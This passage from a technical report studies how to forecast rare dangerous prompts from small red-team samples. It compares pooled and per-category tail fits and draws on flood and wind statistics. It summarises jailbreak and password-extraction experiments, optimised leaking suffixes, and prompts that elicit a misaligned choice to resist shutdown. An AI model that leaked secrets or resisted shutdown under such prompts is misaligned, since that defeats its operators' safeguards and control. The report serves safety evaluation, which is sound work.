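The stratified forecast is closer to the truth for the dangerous traffic, but only because noise happens to raise it. The same noise makes the forecast for harmless traffic at least 26 times too high. True risk differs between the two rows by a factor of about 220, while the pooled forecast differs by a factor of 9 and the largest category forecast by less than 2. An evaluator who sorts the prompts this way gets a higher forecast that is less useful for telling whether dangerous prompts are present.

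Developers who want the worst score rather than a frequency might forecast each category and take the largest result. That maximum also tends to be too high. Figures from Schwarzer and Niekum imply that, for a test of 44 prompts and a deployment of 891, forecasts for a straight tail have a standard deviation of about 2.8 units across tests. If ten categories have the same tail and their errors are roughly normal, the largest forecast will be about 4.3 units above the average one. Each category has only a tenth of the deployment, which lowers its forecast by log 10 ≈ 2.3 units. The largest is still two units above what a pooled fit would give on average, as if the deployment were about seven times larger.

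### Does splitting always lower a measured tail?

A theorem about wealth seems to show which direction the error takes. *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (Taleb and Douady, 2014) studies the share of a total that belongs to the top 1%. A sample tends to underestimate this share when the tail is heavy. For a power law with exponent 1.1, the true share is 66%, but the average estimate is 41% from 1,000 observations and still only 61% from 100 million.

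Splitting the sample provably makes the underestimate worse. For example, the average of the top 1% wealth shares in each European country, weighted by the country's total wealth, is no higher than the top 1% share for Europe as a whole. This is because the richest 1% of every country together make up 1% of Europeans, and the richest 1% of all Europeans own at least as much as any other group of that size.

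This doesn't carry over to the share of prompts above a fixed score, because that share is a mean, and Taleb and Douady note that dividing a sample doesn't affect the estimate of a mean. The bias in a stratified forecast comes from extrapolating beyond the data, and Taleb and Douady's estimator doesn't extrapolate.

The ten highest scores from each of ten categories can't add up to more than the hundred highest scores overall, so the selection argument holds for the choice of scores. But lower scores don't necessarily produce a lower forecast, because the forecast depends on how the scores are spread and on the shape of the tail.

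Their results for mixtures are a closer match. When groups have different power-law exponents, the top share computed from the average exponent is no higher than the average of the groups' top shares, which is no higher than the top share of the whole mixture. For flattening tails, the pooled forecast, the stratified forecast and true survival follow the same order, from lowest to highest, and Jensen's inequality again explains the first inequality.

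### Which directions are fixed

For survival forecasts, the direction of each effect depends on the shape of the category tails.

| Effect on the forecast | Tails flatten | Tails straight | Tails bend downward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate lines from a common threshold | Up | Up | Up |
| Lower thresholds | Down | None | Up |
| Dangerous group absent from a category's sample | Down | Down | Down |
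| Adding noisy forecasts (average over many tests) | Up | Up | Up |

The first row applies when the categories have different tail rates. The third describes a category whose sample lacks the group, compared with the same category when the group is properly represented. The last applies when each fit uses about ten scores and the target is far above the threshold.

When category tails bend downward, only a missed group pulls the forecast down, and sorting a small sample into categories will probably produce an overestimate. When the tails flatten, as in any category with a hidden mixture of straight tails, some effects raise the forecast and others lower it. The stratified forecast can then be above or below the pooled one for reasons unrelated to whether the categories separate dangerous prompts from benign ones.

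## Tests of tail forecasts on language models

Researchers test a tail forecast by scoring many more prompts than the fit needs, fitting the line to a small part of them and comparing the forecast with the scores of the rest. No published study appears to do this with both a pooled and a stratified forecast on the same prompts, so the existing tests show only how well a single line describes one set of prompts. Those sets range from thousands of versions of one question to mixtures designed to make the forecast fail.

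### One question at a time

The largest test covers 19 questions about dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each question, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts from a single set of instructions. They discarded every prompt that contained a key word from the answer, such as "bleach" for chlorine gas. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models.

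Each question got its own line, as in a stratified forecast. The fits used 100 to 1,000 prompts and predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, so the longest extrapolation was 900-fold. (A related experiment forecast the chance of at least one harmful output from up to 500,000 prompts. It drew them with replacement from the same 100,000, so it could not include any riskier prompts.)

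The line's forecasts of the highest probability were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A log-normal curve fitted to all the test scores was wrong by an average of 2.4 orders, a factor of about 250. The line's errors varied widely, and 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the 1.7 average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average.

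The table gives the line's average error in orders of magnitude.

| Prompts used for the test | 10,000 deployed | 50,000 deployed | 90,000 deployed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.15 | 2.20 | 1.33 |
| 500 | 1.41 | 1.71 | 1.43 |
| 1,000 | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.21 |

Larger tests gave better forecasts, but the error hardly grew as forecasts extrapolated further. A hidden mixture should make it grow, so this is mild evidence against strong mixtures within these questions. The evidence is only mild because larger deployments contain prompts with higher p, and the same gap in risk score produces a smaller error in log p as p approaches 1. The last column also rests on few forecasts, since 100,000 prompts can supply only one deployment set of 90,000.

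The Gumbel-tail forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve. Jones and colleagues point out that an unbiased method would be too low half the time, but the Gumbel-tail method tends to be too high even on a straight tail, because of the rank term in its error. A rough calculation from the distribution of that term suggests that forecasts on exactly straight tails would be too low about 40% of the time. Hidden mixtures of straight tails would raise that share, so the observed 34% gives no sign of them, although a few of the 19 questions could have tails that flatten without this showing in the total.

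These prompts are likely to suit a straight-line forecast because they all come from one generator following one set of instructions, and none of the simulated attackers changed tactics after a refusal. Discarding prompts with the key word also removed a group that might have had its own tail. Real users asking about chlorine gas would include students, novelists and people copying jailbreaks from the internet. The two named Claude models date from 2024, and current models may have tails with different shapes.

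Changing only the model that writes the prompts can change the tail. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues compared prompts written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with prompts written by the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example they plot, the highest elicitation probability rose faster with the number of prompts when Sonnet wrote them, so Sonnet's prompts had the lower tail rate. A category containing both sets would then be a hidden mixture, even though every prompt has the same aim.

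The difference in slopes was partly predictable. The researchers forecast which generator would find the riskier prompt for the same money, across 223 combinations of test size, budget and price. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the generator that won more often. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the two results differed by more than a factor of 100.

### Separating bad luck from a wrong shape

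Besides forecasting the score of the single riskiest prompt, Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of how many prompts exceed a fixed score, which is the quantity the underestimation factor concerns. For each of the 19 questions, they drew 1,000 random test sets and forecast the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a level between 10% and 90%. They made a forecast only when that share was below one in m, where m is the number of test prompts. The elicitation probability here was the probability of the key word, given the prompt and the preceding words of a harmful answer.

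They also averaged the forecasts from different test sets on a log scale. Averaging cancels errors from an unlucky choice of test prompts, but not errors from assuming the wrong tail shape. The table converts their average log errors into factors.

| Forecast | Typical error from one test set | Typical error after averaging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Key word of a harmful answer, straight line | 6.3 | 2.4 |
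| Key word of a harmful answer, log-normal curve | 4,500 | 2,800 |
| Useful instructions, measured by sampling | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Misaligned choices, prompts from 21 domains | 11 | about 3.5 |

In the log-normal row, averaging barely reduces the error because nearly every test set gives a forecast that is wrong in the same way, as happens when the assumed shape is wrong. For the straight line, averaging removes more than half of the log error and leaves a factor of 2.4. This is the best published indication of how far off a straight-line forecast is within a uniform category. But it includes the method's own bias as well as any bend in the tail, and the published averages don't distinguish overestimates from underestimates, so we can't treat it as an underestimation factor.

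The row for useful instructions comes from a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers sampled at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 prompts and counted how many contained the key word. This count is closer to real misuse than the probability of one fixed sentence. Many of the resulting tails were nearly straight, but not all, so even a category built around one question can have a tail that bends, although sampling noise makes the bends hard to judge.

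### Twenty-one domains in one fit

The experiment on misaligned choices comes closest to a pooled forecast across known categories. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model what kind of assistant to be. The prompts covered 21 domains, such as sales and medicine, and varied in tone and detail. With each prompt in place, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions, such as whether to resist or accept a temporary shutdown. The elicitation probability was the probability of the misaligned answer.

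The researchers fitted one line per question to prompts from all the domains together. If some domains had much lower tail rates than others, those lines should often have been too low, but they were too low in only 24% of cases. With 100 test prompts, the share of underestimates fell from 27% for 10,000 deployed prompts to 17% for 90,000, whereas an uncorrected mixture would make underestimates more common as the number of deployed prompts grows.

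This doesn't show that all 21 domains had the same tail. Exactly straight tails would give a share of about 40%, so some of the tails probably bent downward, which could have hidden the effect of mixing domains.

The domains were also too common to be well hidden. Suppose one of them had a tail rate of 1 and the other 20 had a rate of 2, with all survival functions starting at t = 0. One prompt in 210 would score above t = log 20 ≈ 3, and half of those prompts would come from the risky domain. In a test of 1,000 prompts, about four of the ten scores used for the fit would come from that domain, so the slope would already partly reflect it. A domain with 0.1% of the prompts would be a harder test.

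Every system prompt had a domain label, and each domain had about 4,700 prompts. That would have been enough to fit a separate line for each domain and compare their sum with the pooled forecast, but the published results don't include this comparison.

### Real prompts marked as toxic

The forecasts did worse on prompts from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts labeled as toxic from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and scored each by the probability that a model would begin its reply with a word from a list of obscene words. They tested eleven models from the Qwen3 family (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) and the Gemma 3 family (270 million to 27 billion). The forecast for the worst deployment prompt was too low for all eleven, with no trend by model size.

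Their detailed results for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest Qwen model, show how large the error can be. They divided the toxic prompts into sets of 2,300. In each set, they fitted a line to the top 50 scores from 250 prompts and used it to forecast the highest score among the other 2,050.

In one set, chosen for its large error, the riskiest deployment prompt had a 3.2% chance of producing an obscene first word. The forecast was about 0.05%, which is 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. Over 200 random splits of the same set, the typical error was 1.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 30. Eight of the 40 sets examined had forecasts even further below the truth.

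The error is larger when expressed as a frequency. The gap between 0.05% and 3.2% is 0.79 units of ψ. Schwarzer and Niekum use a slope equivalent to a tail rate of 6 per unit of ψ in one of their calculations for sets with this ratio of deployment to test prompts. At that tail rate, the line implies that about one prompt in 235,000 is as risky as the worst one, but the worst one appeared in a set of 2,050. This implies that the line underestimates the frequency of such prompts by a factor of over 100, though this estimate is rough because it depends on a single prompt and an assumed rate.

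Agreement among the eleven models is weaker evidence than it may seem, because all of them received prompts from the same source and the same kind of score. A peculiarity of the prompts or the word list could therefore affect every result. The score also depends only on the first word of the reply, but a model can start politely and produce something toxic later, or use an obscene word in a harmless quotation.

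An earlier version of the paper described forecasts that are too high as typical, referring to the method's bias on a well-behaved tail rather than to these toxic prompts. It also examined four scores on WildChat conversations: reply length, the probability of a harmful first word, how improbable the text was under the model, and a toxicity classifier's rating. The tails differed greatly between scores and between test sizes, and Schwarzer and Niekum concluded that different tails need different corrections. We therefore can't assume that forecasts on WildChat will be too low for every score.

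### Does the toxic label contain separate groups?

A hidden mixture is a plausible explanation for the error. The "toxic" category could cover insults, sexual stories and requests to repeat a rude word, and those requests might have a much lower tail rate than insults. But a single group whose tail flattens would cause the same error.

Some of the error also comes from chance. To measure how much, Schwarzer and Niekum calculated the error the same method would make on exactly straight tails with about the same spread of log-probabilities. With 50 scores per fit, the squared error on the real WildChat tails was 6.2 times as large. Chance and the method's own bias therefore account for only about a sixth of the squared error, and the rest comes from the shape of the tails.

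They repeated the comparison for Qwen3-0.6B with test sets of 250 to 4,000 prompts and deployment sets up to 290 times larger.

| Scores used for the line | Squared error on real tails, relative to straight ones |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.7 to 3.7 |
| 50 | 4 to 9 |
| 200 | 22 to 31 |
| 1,000 | 88 |

Using more scores removes most of the error on a straight tail, because that error is mostly noise. A much larger share of the error remained on the real tails. This is strong evidence that the real tails bend, but it doesn't show why.

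In the running example, the two explanations look similar. A line fitted to the mixture at t = 3 is too low by a factor of 57 at t = 10. The same line is too low by about the same factor for a single group whose tail is a generalized Pareto with shape ξ = 0.08 and the same height and slope as the mixture at t = 3. Even at t = 14, the two tails differ only by a factor of about 2.4.

The explanations predict different results in larger tests. A generalized Pareto tail has the same shape ξ above every threshold, so fitting at higher scores never makes a curved tail straight. A mixture of two straight tails becomes straight once nearly all the survivors are dangerous. In the running example, the ξ that matches the local bend rises from 0.04 at t = 3 to about 0.125 at t = 5.3, then falls to 0.004 at t = 10.

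The WildChat tails were not straight in any test, including those with 4,000 prompts. This rules out a mixture in which one straight-tailed group already dominated the tail by that point, but not one with a rarer group or with many groups whose tail rates vary widely. In the running example, the two groups become equally common at one prompt in 4,950, so a test of 4,000 prompts would not have shown a straight tail either.

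It is therefore plausible but unproven that the "toxic" category contains a hidden mixture. Straighter tails within groups of prompts sorted by what they ask for would support this explanation. If every group flattened in the same way, a single curved tail would be the better explanation.

### Mixtures built into the test

In other experiments, the researchers know the hidden groups because they created them. Schwarzer and Niekum built two such settings to train models so that their failures are easier to forecast. The forecasts made before that training provide a test of the argument about missed groups.

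The first setting is a password game. A system prompt gives Qwen3-0.6B a one-word password and tells the model never to reveal it. User prompts then try to extract the password. The elicitation probability is the probability that the model's next word is the password. Most prompts come from four families of fairly hard jailbreaks, but a few end in a string that a computer search optimised to make the model leak the password.

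For each password, forecasts are tested on a set of 935 prompts, three of them optimised. A random 44 serve as the test and the other 891 as the deployment. The test has about an 87% chance of containing none of the optimised prompts, while the deployment almost always contains at least one.

A harder version used a stricter system prompt and new optimised prompts. Over 200 random splits, the forecast for one password was typically wrong by 5.3 orders of magnitude. In the split that Schwarzer and Niekum plot, three deployment prompts had leak probabilities above 10%, and the forecast of the highest was 10.1 orders of magnitude too low. This error was larger than the errors in 199 of the 200 random splits.

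In a first run with a larger, 8-billion-parameter model, many prompts made the model leak the password almost every time, and the forecast error before training was small. A test is unlikely to miss such common prompts, so the highest test scores already show how badly the model can fail.

In another variation, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of jailbreaks and the deployment prompts from the other families. The squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error roughly doubled. An evaluator who fills a "Bangla" category with translated prompts makes the same sampling mistake.

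The second setting uses an agent moving through a small grid instead of a language model. The agent's risk score measures how far its expected reward falls short of the best possible. Most grids have no traps, but about 0.15% are full of them. A test uses 96 grids and a deployment uses 1,920. The chance that the test misses the trap-filled grids while the deployment contains at least one is therefore about 82%.

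Schwarzer and Niekum designed both settings to make the forecast too low, so the errors show that missed groups can cause large underestimates, but not how often they do so in real traffic. The password results also depend on a score based on the next word, which can't detect leaks that come later in a reply. When the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model before training, it leaked the password in 388. In 170 of those (44%), the leak came only after the first word.

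### New wordings of the same requests

Angell and colleagues tested a forecast on the 7,725 rewrites of harmful requests described earlier. They randomly assigned 30% of the rewrites to an evaluation set and 70% to a deployment set. From the elicitation probabilities in the evaluation set, they estimated F(τ), the share of prompts whose probability is at most τ. The chance that at least one of n deployment prompts exceeds τ is then

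1 − F(τ)ⁿ

They report that this gave a reliable approximation at different values of τ. Their elicitation probabilities count any output that a judge model rates as harmful, so these probabilities reflect actual misuse more closely than the probability of a fixed sentence or a first word does.

The extrapolation was short, however, since the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. The split also seems to have put different wordings of the same request in both sets, because Angell and colleagues describe randomly splitting the 7,725 rewrites rather than the 309 requests behind them. If each rewrite had a 30% chance of going into the evaluation set, the chance that a request with 25 rewrites had none there would be 0.7²⁵, or about one in 7,500. Nearly every request in the deployment set would then also have appeared in the evaluation set in a different wording.

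Such a test can show that a forecast works for new wordings of familiar requests, but not that it works for new requests, because the split almost never leaves a whole group out of the evaluation set. Suppose that three of the 309 requests form a dangerous group. On average, about 22 of their 75 rewrites would be in the evaluation set, and the chance that none were would be less than one in a hundred billion. If the researchers instead assigned whole requests to one side or the other, the evaluation set would miss all three about 34% of the time.

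## What flood and wind records show about separating causes

Hydrologists and wind engineers can often tell what caused an extreme event. A river may flood after snowmelt or a hurricane, and a gust may come from a large storm system or a single thunderstorm. Knowing the cause lets them compare one curve fitted to all the events with separate curves fitted to each cause. They have made such comparisons for decades, but no one has yet done so for prompts.

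The usual result is a *return level*, such as the 100-year flood, which is the flow that a river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any one year. If the fitted tail is too low, the estimate of the 100-year flood will be too low as well, and a levee designed for it will overflow more often than planned. *Characterisation of seasonal flood types according to timescales in mixed probability distributions* (2016) warns that this can happen on rivers where the mix of flood types changes as floods get larger, because the fitted curve may follow a common type that is not typical of the largest floods.

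### How independent causes combine

Let Fₖ(x) be the probability that no event from cause k exceeds x during a year. If the causes are independent, the probability that nothing exceeds x is the product

F(x) = F₁(x) · F₂(x) · F₃(x) · …

Zhang, Solari and colleagues (2018), in *Extreme wind speed distribution in a mixed wind climate*, apply this rule to cyclones (here the large storm systems of temperate latitudes, not hurricanes), thunderstorms, and intermediate events that fit neither description. They credit the rule to work by Gomes and Vickery in the late 1970s. At one instrument in the port of Livorno, their fits give a 1% chance per year that a cyclone produces a gust above 35.9 metres per second. The chance is about 2.4% for thunderstorms and 0.2% for intermediate events. The probability of no such gust in a year is 0.99 · 0.976 · 0.998 ≈ 0.964, so the chance of at least one is 3.6%,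 or one year in 28, compared with one year in 100 if an engineer considered only cyclones.

Adding the three percentages also gives 3.6%, because the product and the sum nearly agree when the probabilities are small. The link to prompts is closer than this approximation suggests. Suppose cause k produces λₖ events a year on average, at random times, and a share Sₖ(x) of them exceeds x. Then Fₖ(x) = exp(−λₖSₖ(x)), and the product over all causes is

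F(x) = exp(−Σₖ λₖSₖ(x))

Suppose a deployment has n prompts, and a share wₖ of them belongs to category k. The probability that none scores above t is about exp(−n · Σₖ wₖSₖ(t)), which is the same formula with λₖ = n · wₖ. Multiplying the causes' probabilities of not exceeding a threshold is therefore equivalent to adding the categories' survival functions Sₖ, weighted by their shares of traffic.

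Only the product requires independence. If a thousand users copy the same jailbreak, the expected number of prompts scoring above t is still the sum over categories. But the high scores then come in clusters, so the chance of seeing none is higher than the product gives.

### Gusts at two Italian ports

Zhang and colleagues used about six years of data from four wind instruments, two in Livorno and two in La Spezia. For each instrument, they fitted a Gumbel distribution to each kind of event and another to all the events together. The values in the last column of the table are interpolations between their published return levels.

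| Instrument | Pooled 100-year gust (m/s) | 100-year gust from separate fits (m/s) | Return period of the pooled gust under separate fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Livorno 01 | 38.0 | 40.7 | 40 years |
| Livorno 02 | 37.2 | 39.8 | 42 years |
| La Spezia 02 | 35.7 | 40.4 | 25 years |
| La Spezia 03 | 36.9 | 41.5 | 25 years |

The speeds differ by only 7% to 13%, but the frequencies differ by a factor of 2.4 to 4. For the pooled 10-year gust, the factor is 1.4 to 1.9. The gap grows with rarity for the same reason as in the running example. The thunderstorm tails fall more slowly, at about 0.3 per metre per second compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for the cyclone tails, so thunderstorms supply nearly all the most extreme gusts.

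These figures don't prove that the pooled fits are too low, since nobody has a century of measurements to check them against. Separate lines from similar thresholds tend to give a higher forecast whether or not it is more accurate, so getting higher forecasts for all four instruments is little evidence that the pooled fits are too low.

The separate fits also use few thunderstorms, between 9 and 19 per instrument. The strongest thunderstorm gust at Livorno 01, 33.65 metres per second in December 2011, came in the middle of an intense large-scale storm. Four other instruments in the port recorded the large-scale storm but no clear thunderstorm gust. Zhang and colleagues called the value suspicious, checked it and kept it classified as a thunderstorm gust.

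They published all 19 gusts, so their fit can be repeated without this one. At Livorno 01, leaving it out raises the thunderstorm tail rate from 0.32 to 0.49, the same as the cyclone rate, so the entire difference between the two tails depends on how one event is labelled. The 100-year thunderstorm gust also drops from 40.5 to 34.1 metres per second. These refitted values are derived here and are not published results.

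Other doubtful labels mattered less. The sorting procedure sometimes alternated between "cyclone" and "intermediate" within one storm, and the researchers had to choose a label by judgement. But intermediate events contributed little to the highest gusts, so relabelling a few of them would probably change the 100-year level only slightly.

A longer record can matter as much as separating causes. An earlier analysis for Pisa, 20 km from Livorno, ignored thunderstorms but covered many more years. When scaled to the Livorno instruments, it gave higher gusts than the separate fits.

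A bend in the tail does not always come from a mixture. Cook, Harris and Whiting (2003), in *Extreme wind speeds in mixed climates revisited*, updated Gomes and Vickery's method and applied it to Onslow and Brisbane in Australia. They attribute the bend in the upper tail to slow convergence towards the Gumbel form and reject the view that it shows an upper limit on wind speed.

### Rivers where separation changed little

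Barth, Villarini and White (2019), in *Accounting for Mixed Populations in Flood Frequency Analysis*, studied 43 river gauges in the western United States, each with at least 50 years of annual peak flows. They separated floods caused by atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air) from all other floods and fitted a curve to each class. They weighted the two curves by how often the year's largest flood came from each class, much as a stratified forecast weights categories by traffic.

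Although the two classes of flood had a clear physical meaning, fitting them separately gave results similar to a single curve at 34 of the 43 gauges. Estimates in the upper tail differed notably at the other nine. At these gauges, separation improved the fit most when the two classes had markedly different tail shapes, or when the analysis identified unusually small annual peaks that could distort the curve. The separate fits also had wider confidence intervals in both tails, mainly because each used fewer floods.

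Even a good label may not help when nearly all the events fall into one class. *Mixed populations and annual flood frequency estimates in the western United States* (2017) examined 1,375 gauges with at least 30 years of data. Atmospheric rivers caused about 80–100% of annual peaks in the Pacific Northwest and on the northern California coast, but almost none in eastern Montana or Colorado. Only regions in between, such as the Sierra Nevada and central Arizona, had a substantial mixture, with atmospheric rivers causing 30–70% of peaks.

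*Flow Frequency Mixed-Population Analysis*, by Christensen and Hayes, separates ice-season peaks from open-water peaks in the 1897–2021 record of the Yellowstone River at Glendive, Montana. The curve combining the two groups was almost identical to a single curve fitted without separating them, because nearly all the largest flows occurred in open water.

Ice jams are a serious danger in Glendive because they block the channel and raise the water level even when the flow is modest. One in March 2014 led to evacuations. The analysis of flow missed this danger, so the engineers added a separate analysis of water levels. Similarly, a prompt category can look safe if its risk score measures the wrong thing. For example, a score based on the first word of a reply misses a password leaked later on.

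### Separation after a surprise

Christensen and Hayes also describe how separate curves helped on the Elkhorn River in Nebraska. The need for them became apparent only in March 2019, when rain fell on a record snowpack and caused an extraordinary flood. After that, a single curve could no longer realistically fit the record at the West Point gauge. Separate curves for snowmelt and rainfall, fitted to data from 1961 to 2020 and then combined, fit more realistically.

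This is weak evidence about forecasting, because the engineers chose the separation after the flood and judged the fit partly on it. Nobody seems to have checked whether the two classes, fitted to data up to 2018, would have given a useful warning. The case still shows that a record of more than fifty years can contain no obvious sign of a flood type that later dominates the tail.

The classes were also approximate. There were too many gauges to investigate every flood, so the engineers labelled peaks from January to March as snowmelt and the rest as rainfall. They checked 14 floods from February and March at West Point and found that seven came from snowmelt, five from rain on snow (which they counted as snowmelt) and two from rain alone. Labelling by date had therefore misclassified one in seven of these floods.

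*Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency* (England, Cohn and colleagues, 2018), the US federal guideline known as Bulletin 17C, says that separate curves may be more reliable when floods have distinct and generally independent causes. It rejects separating floods by calendar period unless the weather conditions behind them clearly differ between periods. If an analyst has no objective and hydrologically meaningful way to separate the floods, the guideline requires a single curve. For prompts, this rule makes most sense with small samples, where arbitrary categories force each category's line to start at a lower threshold.

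### When a comparison changes more than the categories

A higher forecast from separate curves may have several causes at once. In *Addressing Mixed Populations in Flood Frequency Analyses*, Breverman, Bartles and colleagues separated floods in five gauge records on the Lehigh River in Pennsylvania into those caused by tropical cyclones, rain on snow and other rainfall. They then combined the three curves with the product rule. The resulting estimates for 50- to 100-year floods differed from the single-curve estimates by 9% to 85% and were generally higher. For more frequent floods, the difference was smaller, and at two gauges part of the combined curve was lower than the single curve.

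Separating the causes can't explain all of this difference, because the two methods used different data and distributions. The single curve used one peak a year and included historical floods from before the gauges existed. The separate curves could use several floods a year, with peaks estimated from daily averages, and left out the historical information.

The tropical-cyclone class dominated the highest floods but had the fewest floods overall. All but one gauge had fewer than ten, too few to fit a curve, so the researchers assigned frequencies by rank. In an 80-year record, this method gives the largest flood a frequency of once in 81 years. The flood of August 1955 was the largest at Bethlehem since at least 1786, and Breverman and colleagues say it might remain the largest on the Lehigh for another 200 years. If so, its assigned frequency is too high and the separate forecast overestimates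 the risk.

The labels for tropical-cyclone floods were fairly reliable. The researchers counted a flood as tropical if a storm track had passed within 250 km of the gauge shortly before, and this rule agreed with historical storm reports for every tropical-cyclone flood. The labels were less accurate at separating ordinary rain from rain on snow, but those mistakes mattered less for the highest floods. The 250 km limit is still a choice, and an earlier study used 500 km.

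A simulation can avoid these problems because the true curve is known. Fischer (2021), in *Comparison of annual maximum series and flood-type-differentiated mixture models*, simulated five types of flood and compared a single curve fitted to annual maxima with separate curves for each type. In one setting, two types had heavier and wider tails. With 100 years of data, the average error in estimates of the 100-year flood was 61% for the single curve and 8% for the separate curves. Fischer interprets the 61% as an underestimate caused partly by mixing.

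We can't tell from this simulation whether pooling underestimates floods. In another setting, all five types had the same distribution, so there was no mixture to distort the single curve, but the curve was still 41% too low. As printed, the formulas seem to add the flood threshold to the annual maxima twice. They also put more floods into each simulated year than the "true" curve assumes. For five identical types, these formulas give a single curve that is about 39% too high, which is nearly the size of the published error but in the opposite direction. The published root-mean-square error for the same setting is 0.217, which is impossible if the average error is 0.408.

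### Limits of the comparison with prompts

Flood types have physical definitions that don't depend on the height of the flood, so an engineer can identify the type from the storm's track or the amount of snow that melted. Prompts are just as easy to label by language and task, but those labels are not causes of failure.

The same physical cause can produce floods with different tails in different regions. Fischer and Schumann (2024), in *Spatial coherences of flood-generating processes in Europe*, find that heavy rain produces the most extreme floods in the Alps, while snowmelt produces the largest peaks in northern Europe. Similarly, the riskiest way of writing Bangla differed between language models.

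Prompt forecasts also extrapolate much further than flood and wind forecasts. Estimating a 100-year flood from 50 years of data means extrapolating by a factor of two, and the Italian wind study extrapolated by a factor of about 17. Going from 3,390 test prompts to a billion deployed ones means extrapolating by a factor of about 300,000. Mixtures can change the frequency of a 100-year gust by a factor of four, and they could cause much larger errors over the longer range of a prompt forecast.

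Flood forecasts assume that past floods represent future ones. England and colleagues name climate change and new construction as reasons this may fail. Unlike storms, which don't respond to a higher levee, users change their prompts after a refusal and share the versions that work. A successful jailbreak can quickly increase the share of traffic from a dangerous group of prompts, or create a group that did not exist during the test. Developers also retrain their models, which changes the risk scores even if the prompts stay the same.

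If a category has too few high scores for a reliable fit, evaluators can often collect or write more prompts for it within days, whereas hydrologists may wait decades for another hurricane to hit the same river. The new prompts improve the forecast only if they resemble the ones users will send.

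## Detecting and reducing the error inside a category

A developer has to decide about a release before the billion deployed prompts arrive, so any sign that a category's line is too low must come from the test. Several checks can detect a mixture, but only of groups that appear in the sample. The calculations for the running example, the label test and the bounds on unseen groups are this report's own derivations, not published results.

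### Looking for a bend

A mixture of straight tails makes the plot of log S flatten at high scores, but detecting this takes a lot of data. For a straight tail, the variance of the excesses above a threshold equals the square of their mean. In the running example, with the threshold at t = 3, the variance is about 21% larger than that. To detect the difference four times out of five, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, an evaluator would need roughly 900 scores above t = 3, which would take about 300,000 test prompts.

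By then, the evaluator also has nearly enough scores above t = 6 to start the line there, which removes most of the error.

The plot can also bend when the true tail is straight, because the usual estimated survivals, i/(M + 1), place the top scores too close together. The highest point is about 0.58 too high on the log S axis and the second about 0.27, so the end of the tail looks flatter than it is. Schwarzer and Niekum find that Gringorten's older rule, (i − 0.44)/(M + 0.12), removes nearly all of this distortion.

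Even a real bend doesn't prove that there is a mixture, since a single group's tail can flatten too.

### Moving the threshold

An evaluator can refit the line with more or fewer of the top scores and see whether the slope changes. If the tail is straight, the slope should change only by chance. The table shows what would happen in the running example with 3,390 prompts if the evaluator estimated the tail rate as one divided by the average excess.

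| Scores used | Threshold | Expected tail rate | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 1.96 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.89 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.71 | 0.54 |

The estimates move towards the dangerous group's rate of 1, as they should. But they change by 0.25 in total, less than half the standard error of the last estimate, so most tests of this size would show nothing convincing.

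The Gumbel-tail method's forecasts are biased upward on a straight tail, but the bias shrinks as k, the number of scores used, grows. For a deployment ten times as large as the test, the forecast exceeds the highest deployed score by an average of 0.79 units with ten scores and about zero with 79. A flattening tail also makes the forecast fall as k rises, because adding lower scores makes the fitted line steeper. An evaluator who sees this fall could therefore diagnose a mixture where there is none.

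Schwarzer and Niekum describe a version of the method without this drift, based on a classical result. It changes three things:

1. The i-th highest of M scores goes at the average value of −log S for that rank, which is 1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/M.
2. The regression predicts scores from these values, instead of the other way round.
3. For N deployed prompts, the evaluator reads the line at 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

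On a straight tail, the average forecast then equals the average highest deployed score for every k. They also prove that no fixed set of positions achieves this for the regression that Jones and colleagues use.

Beirlant and colleagues found that the estimated tail shape of Belgian car insurance claims changed with k, the number of largest claims used. Their method, which partly corrects for the bend, gave an estimate of around 0.5 when k was 200 or more, but between 0.3 and 0.4 when k was smaller. They remark that mixtures in the extreme tail are quite common in such data. The tail became lighter towards the top, whereas a mixture of straight tails would become heavier.

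### Forecasting the rest of the test

The evaluator can also fit the line to a small part of the test and forecast the rest, as in the published experiments. This measures the forecast error itself, but over a shorter extrapolation than the real forecast requires.

Suppose the evaluator in the running example fits a line to 339 of the 3,390 prompts, giving it the exact slope at the score that ten of them exceed on average. The line predicts that 8.5 of the other 3,051 prompts will score above t = 3, while the true expected number is 9.0. No evaluator could detect this difference, yet a line fitted in the same way to all 3,390 prompts is too low by a factor of 57 at t = 10.

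The check becomes useful with a hundred times as many prompts. A line fitted to 3,390 of 339,000 prompts predicts about four scores above t = 6 among the rest, but the evaluator should find about ten. A single fit to ten scores is too noisy to be conclusive, so the evaluator would have to average the error over many random splits and compare the average error with the error on simulated straight tails.

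Random splits put prompts from every common group on both sides of the split. Holding out one whole source of prompts at a time, such as a dataset or a team of testers, is a harder test because it shows how badly the forecast fails when a group of that kind is missing. It can't show how the forecast does on a kind of prompt that no source contains.

### Shuffling the labels

Evaluators usually know more about a prompt than its category. They may also know its length, source, script or arrival time. Any of these attributes might be related to a hidden group, and evaluators can check whether they are without knowing what the group is.

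When an evaluator splits a category, noise alone tends to raise the forecast, so a useful test is to compare the increase from splitting by a real attribute with the increase from splitting by a random one with classes of the same size.

1. Take the prompts in the category that score above one threshold, and fit a single line to them.
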